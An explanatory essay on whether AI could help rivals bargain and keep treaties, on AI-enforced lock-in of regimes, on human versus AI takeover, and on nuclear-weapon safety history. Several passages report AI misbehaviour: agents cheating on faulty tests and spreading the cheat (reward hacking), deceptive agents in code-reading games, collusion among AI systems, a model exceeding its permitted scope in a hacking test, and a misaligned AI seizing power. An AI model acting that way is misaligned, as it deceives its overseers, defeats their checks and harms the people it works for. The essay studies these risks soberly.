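Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought Japan would never dare to attack and refused any serious concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, partly because Japanese spies had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses. Showing Russia the war plan might have won concessions, but it would have ruined the plan. Claiming to have a good army would have achieved nothing, since a weak state would claim the same.

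AI might offer a way around this. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rivals could send AI delegates to negotiate, and that the delegates, unlike human diplomats, could then forget everything except the deal. Each government could therefore give its delegate the relevant secrets. Japan's delegate could have shown the war plan to Russia's delegate without any Russian general learning it.

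The scheme fails if a government gives its delegate forged documents. Intent alignment doesn't help, because a delegate that does what its government wants will also bluff for it. The delegates would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as readings from instruments that both sides had inspected. The terms would also reveal information about the other side's strength. If Russia's delegate recommended large concessions, the generals would guess that Japan was stronger than they had thought, and might send reinforcements before signing.

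AI could also check whether a rival was keeping a deal. Governments dislike inspections partly because an inspector looking for a banned weapon also sees the permitted ones. An AI inspector could examine a whole laboratory and report only whether it had found a violation. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer that nobody developed biological weapons, but a ban is very hard to verify. An AI inspector might make verification easier, although it could check only the sites it was allowed into, and both governments would have to be confident that it reported only the verdict.

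### What mediation experiments have tested

The best-known experiment on AI mediation used a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings like votes in a ranked-choice election. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. A full round takes about 15 minutes.

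In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people and repeated the test in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the British population. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Disagreement fell in groups with AI mediation but not in groups with no mediator. The AI wasn't perfectly neutral, though. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that it gave minority views more than their proportional weight after participants criticized its initial statements.

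These results are encouraging for a cheap and fast tool, but the participants had no reason to lie about their opinions, and nobody had to act on the statement they approved. The leaders Fearon describes may understand each other's wishes well and still hide their strength. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can draft terms people like, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI can get rivals to tell the truth.

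Contests between AI negotiators are a little closer to bargaining between rivals, because each negotiator tries to get the better deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) ran a large competition in which negotiators instructed to be warm did well, as cooperative strategies did in earlier game-theory tournaments. Negotiators instructed to be domineering claimed a larger share within the agreements they reached. However, skill learned in rehearsal may not carry over to real negotiations. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) trained a negotiator on isolated one-to-one talks, and it struck far fewer deals once rivals were competing for the same scarce customers. A negotiator of the same design trained against rivals avoided that collapse but failed because the data it received in use did not match its training data. Two great powers bargaining over superintelligence could not rehearse with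 the real stakes in play.

### Promises nobody can enforce

Commitment problems are harder to solve because they remain even when both sides have full information. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

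Fearon thinks preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, is the more common case. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

Extending the $100 example with invented numbers shows how this might work in an AI race. States A and B divide $100 every year for ten years. A war costs each side $20 once, and the winner takes the full $100 each year from then on. This year they are evenly matched, but next year A will have superintelligence and a 95% chance of winning a war.

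If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = $480. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.05 × 900 − 20 = $25 to B, so A will need to leave it only about $25 over the remaining nine years. Even if A gives B all of the first year's $100, B ends up with about $125. B therefore attacks, although an equal split kept for ten years would give each state $500. A would promise that split today, but B would be right not to believe it, because A would have no reason to keep the promise next year.

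In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia was growing stronger and could not credibly promise to use its future strength with restraint. In 1946, a plan for international control of atomic energy failed when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union trusted the other enough to move first.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably constrain their automated armies to obey a treaty, or that a neutral "treaty bot" could enforce it. If A's army would refuse any order to break the equal split, B could believe A's promise and would have no reason to attack.

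A reliable alignment method would let engineers build such a system, but the government that owned it would have to choose a very unusual alignment target. An intent-aligned army obeys its owner, while a treaty needs one that stops obeying when its owner cheats. The owner must also be unable to retrain the army, switch it off or secretly build another one. Mistakes would still need correcting, so a sensible treaty might allow retraining or shutdown only if both governments agreed. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even then, such an agreement could continue indefinitely after both sides had come to regret it.

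Researchers are testing milder ways to hold AI agents to a deal. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four: repeated dealings, reputation, a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance, and a contract that shares the gains from cooperating. In the mediator and contract games, the agents propose the terms and vote on them. Repetition works only if nobody knows when the dealings will end, and a race that one side can win permanently has a last round. That leaves mediators and contracts, but someone must make sure states can't ignore them.

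### Programs that read each other

Computer programs have an advantage over people in making promises because others can read their code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this to show how two sides could escape the prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would gain by holding back. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

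In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. One possible program holds back if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. The table gives your payoff for each pair of programs.

| Your program | Rival always holds back | Rival always races | Rival submits the matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
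| Always hold back | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always race | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The matching program | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If your rival has submitted the matching program, your best reply is to submit it too, since any other text makes your rival race. Both sides then hold back and get 3, and neither can gain by switching, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. It doesn't require generosity or an outside authority to punish anyone. But two programs that always race are also an equilibrium, so the players still have to coordinate on the better one.

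The matching program is brittle, because one extra comma in a rival's text would start a race. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a sturdier design. It cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what the simulation does. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation happens to cooperate and all the others copy it. Against this design, a rival that always races gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

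Other programs search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, and race if they don't find one. Two such programs cooperate if they have enough room to search, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into software that checks proofs and also studied programs that get only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible, and more cooperation survived when successful programs spread and displaced unsuccessful ones.

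Duclaux and colleagues meant this partly as a warning, because AI systems that developers set to check one another might also use transparency to collude. Solving alignment would prevent AI systems from colluding against their owners, but it would not stop two companies' sales agents from agreeing to keep prices high, since their owners might welcome that.

### What one side would have to prove

Every program in these games sees either its opponent's code or reliable information about it. A government, by contrast, would have to show its rival that its AI will keep the treaty in situations that have never come up, that this AI controls the weapons, and that the government has no other AI in reserve. Solving alignment would give the developer good reason to trust its own system, but it wouldn't prove any of this to the rival, which did not observe the training and has only the developer's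 word.

Large neural networks are also much harder to read than a few lines of code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read 239 short programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names. Newer models would probably do better. But an error rate of one in eight would be far too high for a treaty about superintelligence, and these programs were tiny and openly available.

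In the same study, AI agents wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds. Some agents were told to cooperate, some to deceive and some simply to score as highly as possible. The deceptive and selfish agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. In simulations, which types spread depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators could last, but so could a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the selfish agents took over completely. So full access to the other side's code made cooperation possible, but not the natural result.

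Rivals might find it easier to build a treaty system together than to inspect one that someone else had built. They could agree on its rules and training data, apply the reliable alignment method in front of both sides' engineers, and run the result on chips that both had examined. Neither would then have to work out the system's intentions from its parameters. They would still have to rule out tampering by their own engineers, and each would learn a lot about the other's methods. The idea fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that countries could make AI treaties more easily if they could verify that each other's models followed a published set of rules.

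### Cheating that spreads

If states used AI to run a treaty, it would probably involve thousands of agents, and agents that follow rules when working alone may break them when working with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only with a cheat that their instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault, or submit correct code and fail the test.

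In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat. Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

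Some findings are more reassuring. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Cheating also mostly did not carry over when a new agent started a new problem with only its predecessor's written notes.

These agents weren't aligned in the sense assumed here, since they broke a plain instruction, and the tasks were programming exercises in which nobody lost anything. If alignment were solved, agents would not copy a breach merely because others had got away with it, but they might copy it because their owners wanted them to. If one state's agents broke a small rule and the treaty's automatic check did not flag it, the other state might well tell its own agents to do the same. Testing one AI at a time would not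 reveal this risk.

### A sure share or a chance at everything

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war. States can usually add money or other concessions to a deal, and they have bought and sold whole territories in the past. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. For example, two countries could toss a coin for sole control of superintelligence, but the loser would need a reason to accept the result and would have to trust the winner afterwards. The benefits are much easier to divide than control, since the countries could share income, medicines and access to the system.

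MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that sharing should be attractive because there would be so much to share. They think a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that exist after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Both options give the same share on average, but if the total is enormous, the first fifth would cover almost everything a country could want for its people, and the rest would add much less.

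Suppose the value of a share grows with its square root, so that a share four times as large is worth twice as much. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about as much as a 45% chance of everything. The table shows which guaranteed shares each side would accept instead of racing, given the leader's chance of winning.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
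|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | About 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Nothing |

A leader has less reason to make a deal as it becomes more certain of winning, and once the winner is known, it has no incentive to share. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse think rivals must strike a deal early. Even then, the promise would bind the winner only if something could enforce it.

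The argument is weaker for leaders who care mainly about beating each other. A government that regards its rival's 20% as a threat won't be satisfied with 80%, however rich that makes its people. Fearon assumes that leaders generally dislike all-or-nothing gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception. A race for superintelligence would be dangerous if even one of the main competitors liked such gambles.

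Timing is another problem, because rivals would be most willing to sign while the outcome was uncertain, but the AI that could enforce the deal might not exist until one of them was about to win. An early deal would have to rely on things that inspectors can already check and that a winner could not quickly replace. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of chip-making spread across democratic countries, to avoid concentrating power too much. A similar arrangement between rivals would make a promise to share more believable, because a winner that still needed the loser's factories would have a reason to honour it.

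## Whether bad rule or bad values could become permanent

AI systems could keep enforcing a treaty after everyone who signed it wanted to end it, and they could keep a dictatorship in power after the dictator was gone. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians in the 1970s, but they lost power after less than four years, and the survivors could start again. An equally brutal catastrophe would be much worse if people could never recover from it.

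Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a 10% chance of a 30-year tyranny and a 1% chance of a million-year one. The expected time under tyranny is 3 years for the short one and 10,000 years for the long one, so anyone who gives every generation equal weight should worry far more about the long one. Someone who cares only about the next 50 years would count an expected half a year for the long one, and would worry more about the short one. People can therefore disagree about how much permanence matters because they give future generations different weight. They also disagree about whether any regime could last that long.

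### How a regime could preserve itself

Lock-in is a situation in which particular rulers, institutions or values become extremely hard to change. The best-known argument that AI could cause it is in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AI to enforce the constitution and makes every military and police robot obey that AI. It stores copies of the AI in many places so that no single attack can destroy it. As the working copies learn and change, the original checks that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to a supreme court that could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant.

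Human institutions drift because each new generation of officials learns the rules and understands them a little differently, but a computer file can stay unchanged. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies of a file, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage in any year, and repairs damaged copies every year by majority vote. The vote would fail only if at least five copies were damaged in the same year, which would happen about once in 8 trillion years. This assumes that copies fail independently, which would not be true if an enemy attacked all nine at once.

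Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a digital system could preserve a detailed statement of values without losing any of it, which requires little more than good storage. They also think AI institutions could competently pursue those values until something outside stopped them, which requires solved alignment and AI able to do every job the regime depends on. Their boldest claim is that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Lasting trillions of years would also require settling other star systems, because Earth will stay habitable for only hundreds of millions.

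The writer Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he named this claim as a weak point of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are much more thorough, but they too are reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

A regime wouldn't need all this machinery at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the regime becomes permanent depends on how its risk of falling changes from one period to the next. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the regime would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, but it would be certain to fall eventually. If the risk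 halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

### How autocracies have ended

No modern autocracy has come close to being permanent. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It counts a regime as continuing when a new leader comes from the same ruling group under the same basic rules. On average, a leader lasted about seven years before others forced him out, and a regime lasted about twice as long.

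Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2% chance of collapse in any year, while military regimes had about a 13% chance. At a steady 2%, half of all monarchies would fall within 34 years, and about 13% would survive a century. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about one in 1.4 million. The claim about lock-in therefore depends on AI removing nearly every cause of collapse, since a regime only ten times as durable as a monarchy would probably fall within a few centuries.

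Long-serving rulers give the best idea of what those causes are. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied how autocrats other than monarchs lost power between 1992 and 2019 after holding it for at least 20 years. They also separately examined personalist rulers, who concentrate power in their own hands instead of sharing it with a party or a military junta.

| How the ruler lost power | All rulers with 20 years or more | Personalist rulers with 20 years or more | What AI that obeyed the ruler would change |
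|---|---|---|---|
| Death in office | 31% | 40% | Might delay it; the regime could continue afterwards |
| Popular revolt | 24% | 20% | Robot police would not refuse to fire |
| Coup | 10% | Less than 10% | No officers to join the plot |
| Civil war | Not given | 13% | Harder for rebels, unless another state armed them well |
| Foreign occupation | Rare | Rare | Little, if the invader's AI was as good |

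Most of the remaining rulers left in other ways, such as resigning under pressure. Revolts and coups both depend on people close to the ruler. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that once crowds were in the streets, the outcome depended on whether the security forces protected the ruler. Obedient AI would therefore prevent the kinds of removal that rely on somebody refusing an order, which together account for about a third of cases.

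Death is the most common way for dictators to leave office, but it seldom brings down the regime. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, 2016) covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. It reports that the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when dictators left office in other ways. The ruling elite has a strong incentive to agree quickly on a successor who will protect its privileges.

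A ruler's death can change how a regime behaves. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-serving autocrat leaves, as it did when Khrushchev followed Stalin. So an AI system that kept obeying a dead ruler's wishes would remove a chance of milder government, even where democracy was unlikely.

Past autocracies also give some reason to fear rulers who entrench themselves. Democracy followed in 24% of cases when an autocrat had ruled for 20 years or more, compared with 48% when the rule was shorter. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think long rule itself explains part of this gap, because the ruler weakens every institution that could later support a democracy.

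### Whom or what the AI obeys

If an AI is aligned to a living ruler's wishes, the ruler can still change course. If a dictator decided to free political prisoners, the police would obey at once. But when the ruler died, the people with access to the AI might fight over whose wishes it should follow next.

A ruler could try to avoid dying. MacAskill expects advanced AI to speed up medical progress enough to extend life greatly. He also imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, copies of which could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. This would preserve the ruler's habits of mind, including his ability to change his mind, though nobody around him would disagree with him.

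Aligning an AI to a fixed text can also make bad values permanent, even without a tyrant, because the text's writers may not yet have noticed that they are wrong. The American Constitution of 1787, whose writers believed they had founded a free republic, required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. It also forbade any amendment before 1808 that would stop the import of slaves. Americans abolished slavery by amendment in 1865, after a civil war. An AI that enforced the 1787 text as its writers understood it would have returned people who escaped for as long as it ran, and if the text had allowed no amendments, nobody could have told it to stop.

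Values could also become fixed without any central ruler. People will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps one day those of their children. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older generations die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works this way, a generation might end it by designing successors who share its opinions. A dictator could also use this power to design a population that approves of him, and he would then have no need to spy on it.

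People might even make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill thinks future technology could let a religious zealot or a party loyalist choose a belief that no evidence could change, and that social pressure might push others to do the same with their community's favoured opinions. This would matter most if those people lived for a very long time and held power throughout.

### Deals that neither side can leave

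Binding treaties raise a similar problem, because an enforcer that neither side can dismiss will keep enforcing the terms even if they turn out to be a mistake. Waiting until everyone understands the world better would avoid this, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes support for delay as widespread.

The paper objects that some good deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain, such as a promise rivals make, before either is clearly ahead, to share the gains from AI. A summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposes safeguards for early deals. Each side would have to show that it understood the terms, neither could stake more than a set share of its future resources, and someone could cancel a deal that was clearly misconceived when the parties signed it. With a 10% limit, for example, a country that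 regretted its deal would still have 90% of its future resources.

Committing too hastily could also lock both sides into a fight. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something they both want. If each commits before it can see the other's commitment, the demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. Solved alignment would make this worse, since a less reliable successor might have given way. The parties could avoid this by committing in stages, with each stage depending on what the other side had verifiably done.

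### Rivals, second thoughts and expiry dates

Robin Hanson objects that permanence requires one power to take over everywhere. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says the only scenario that seems remotely able to produce this is a single AI project rapidly outgrowing the rest of the world, which he doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so no lock-in would last forever.

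A regime that lasted even a thousand years would be a catastrophe for everyone who lived under it, so the point about aliens is not very reassuring. Hanson's objection about rivals is more serious. Foreign competition has often forced governments to reform, and a country that refused to change might fall behind. But an AI-run state could keep its goals fixed while updating its weapons, factories and tactics, so it would not have to be as backward as rigid regimes have usually been.

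MacAskill also thinks a regime could last without conquering anyone if defence became much easier than attack. Several dictatorships could then coexist indefinitely. He thinks this is especially plausible between star systems, where whoever arrived first might keep their claim forever. On Earth, defence has never stayed easier than attack for long, because someone has always invented a better weapon. MacAskill expects such inventions to stop once people have discovered nearly every technology, but nobody knows when that will be or whether the last inventions will favour attack or defence.

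Rulers may also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reflect at length or give up power, but he thinks both are unlikely because dictators don't have to listen to opposing arguments, and the people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. One commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* argues that power mostly corrupts rulers by surrounding them with flatterers who misinform them, and that aligned AI would solve this. However, aligned AI would help only those rulers who asked it for the truth.

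Rulers also stay in power because they fear what will happen if they leave. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing power. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, tried to retire safely in 2019 by handing the presidency to a chosen successor and keeping control of the security council. In January 2022 the successor forced him off the council and arrested his allies. Although AI could help keep dictators in power, it might also make some willing to leave if both sides trusted it to enforce a retirement agreement.

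The most practical safeguard is to let people change the rules. Forethought's essay collection *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. If an agreement ends unless the parties renew it, they can escape a mistake by doing nothing. An AI-enforced constitution could expire every 20 years unless voters renewed it.

The record of presidential term limits suggests how well such provisions hold. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite Kristin McKie's finding that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed. So the limits held in roughly five cases out of six. But of 13 autocrats who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, 12 stayed for at least another decade or died in office.

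An army of robots aligned to the constitution could strengthen such limits by refusing to obey a president whose term had ended, provided the president could not retrain it. But a temporary majority can easily abuse rules that are easy to amend, so the hardest provision to get right is the one that determines who may amend the others.

### A human ruler or a misaligned AI

A human dictatorship that lasted forever might be no better than rule by an AI that had escaped control. If such a dictatorship is possible, solving alignment would bring less benefit, because it would also help people trying to seize power.

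Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that an AI might be a better ruler than a human. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI systems to be kind and can watch them much more closely than a parent can watch a child. Humans may also be vengeful or sadistic, while an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be. Davidson thinks a superintelligent ruler would make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

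The relevant comparison is between a human and an AI that have both decided to seize power. The AI could have worse values even if AIs have better values on average. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better, and the scores follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. The AI scores are more spread out because we know less about what AI will want. If only those scoring −3 or lower seize power, the humans who do so score about −3.3 on average and the AIs about −4.4.

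Davidson accepts this point but thinks it is weaker than it looks. Whether an AI takes over depends more on its respect for limits than on how good its aims are, so an AI that seized power might still want broadly good things. He admits that training increasingly rewards AI for finishing tasks, which may teach it to care about little else. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

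Replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong focus on extinction. One commenter argues that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, and that many such goals would lead to everyone's death, which almost no competent human wants. As long as people are alive, even under a tyrant, their situation might improve. Another commenter answers that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler who could replace everyone with AI would not have that reason.

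In early 2025, Davidson called the leading models "really nice and ethical", but later evidence is less favorable. In Vaid's experiments, agents broke a plain rule after seeing a teammate get away with it, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in a government hacking test. These results make it harder to assume that training has given AI systems good values, though they don't show what such a system would do with the world if it took over.

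Whether human tyranny would be worse than a takeover by a misaligned AI depends on whether the AI would leave people alive and whether the human ruler would ever lose power. If the AI would kill everyone, human tyranny is better in almost every case, with endless torture the exception. If the AI would ignore people and leave them some room to live, a cruel human ruler could easily be worse.

### How many people should share power

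Both cases look worse than a world where many people share power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best future would come from having between 10,000 and a million powerholders, considering only the effects of having different values among them.

One of its models is an auction of the resources of space. Most people want a good life nearby and don't bid for distant galaxies. A few people, called bodhisattvas, would use those galaxies for the best purposes, while some rivals want them for incompatible purposes. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals split the galaxies equally, the future achieves B / (B + R) of its possible value, or none of it if neither group is present. A further version adds destroyers, any one of whom can ruin everything.

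The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column also assumes that one in a million is a destroyer.

| People sharing power | Average share of possible value | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

A group of 25, the size that nonplus used to define an extreme seizure of power, would achieve about 0.25%. Adding people helps by raising the chance that the group includes someone exceptional, so it stops helping once that is almost certain. The harm from adding them depends on whether a single person could destroy so much, which Forethought thinks somewhat unlikely.

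Larger ruling groups have other advantages. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on a shared good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves. They will all gain from a joint agreement to pay for it only if at least 1,000 people join. Rulers may also think better when equals challenge them, and most of that benefit comes from moving from one ruler to between ten and a hundred.

Forethought treats the numbers as very rough, since they depend on guesses about how many people are exceptionally good or bad. The model also assumes that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so 100 plotters might bring little more variety than one. Forethought concludes that preventing a coup by a few people is particularly important, more so than preventing a gradual rise in inequality that leaves many people with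 wealth. Its models leave out fairness, which it thinks would favour spreading power more widely than the models suggest. Even a million powerholders would be only about one person in 8,000, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

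## Why nuclear danger outlasted safe warheads

A danger can last for generations without any ruler or treaty becoming permanent. Nuclear war is still possible, though governments have changed many times since 1945. People who expect a large residual risk from aligned AI often argue from this history that engineers learned to build warheads that don't explode by accident, but states went on threatening one another with them. That is mostly right, but the safe designs took decades to reach the weapons, warning systems stayed unreliable, and political decisions have reduced the danger as well as caused it.

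### Warheads that survive a crash

A modern nuclear weapon produces a nuclear explosion only if the detonators around its shell of ordinary explosive all fire at the same instant, so that the shell squeezes the nuclear material evenly. According to Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, an explosion that starts at a single point, as in a fire or a crash, destroys the weapon and may scatter radioactive material but causes no nuclear explosion. The greater worry is that stray electricity might fire all the detonators together.

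In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which nearly exploded. According to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. A simple low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard, still in force, that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any one accident. Sandia's engineers then found that circuit boards and switches behaved unpredictably in fires, so they put the critical parts behind a barrier that blocks electricity. A switch called a strong link lets power through only after receiving a complicated signal that an accident is extremely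 unlikely to produce. Another part, the weak link, fails early in a fire, so the weapon is disabled before the barrier fails.

Designers combine several such safeguards. If two each fail in one accident out of 1,000, both will fail in one out of a million, provided their failures are independent. If a shared flaw defeated both in one accident out of 10,000, the risk of both failing would be about 100 times higher.

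Other devices protect against theft and disobedience. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes permissive action links, which are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming, and launch codes that missile and bomber crews must receive from outside. But these locks work only if people set them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force for years set the launch locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delays. The Air Force denied this.

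The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* lists 32 serious accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Two of them, at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, scattered radioactive material widely. The list leaves out lesser mishaps. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. No country is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion.

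If 32 modern warheads that met the 1968 standard went through accidents like these, the chance of a nuclear explosion would be about 1 in 31,000. The early weapons were much less safe, so it was probably partly luck that none caused a nuclear explosion.

The safe design also spread slowly. Weaver reports that only half of American weapons had it in 1990, about two decades after Sandia's engineers proposed it. Refitting old weapons was expensive, and military officials feared that an extra safety device might stop a weapon from working in a war. These drawbacks, which are similar to those of safety measures in the AI industry, kept a known method out of thousands of weapons. By 2012, however, participants in an American workshop on nuclear safety were far more worried about command and control than about the warheads.

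### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba's communist government from the United States, which had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles the year before. He also wanted to narrow the American nuclear lead. The United States had more than seven times as many warheads and had placed missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet border. Historians disagree about which aim mattered more, and some think he also hoped to gain leverage over Berlin.

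Before the Cuban missile crisis, each side misjudged the other. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later said that Kennedy had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not go, but the missiles were already on their way. American intelligence analysts concluded that month that Khrushchev probably wouldn't take the risk of putting missiles there. Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept them once they were in place, as he himself had put up with American missiles in Turkey. Warnings between states that hope to deter one another's AI projects could also come too late.

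An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb them and invade. He chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. American officials did not know that about 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly four times their estimate, or that the troops had around 100 short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Moscow had ordered its commander there not to fire them without permission, but historians doubt it could have physically stopped him.

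The most dangerous day was 27 October. Without asking Moscow, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. Another American spy plane got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it. Khrushchev had also sent Kennedy two letters. The first asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba, but the second also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey, and some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge.

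That afternoon American destroyers found a Soviet submarine, B-59, near the blockade line and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the message apparently never reached the crew. They had been out of contact with Moscow, their batteries were nearly flat, and the heat on board was extreme. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

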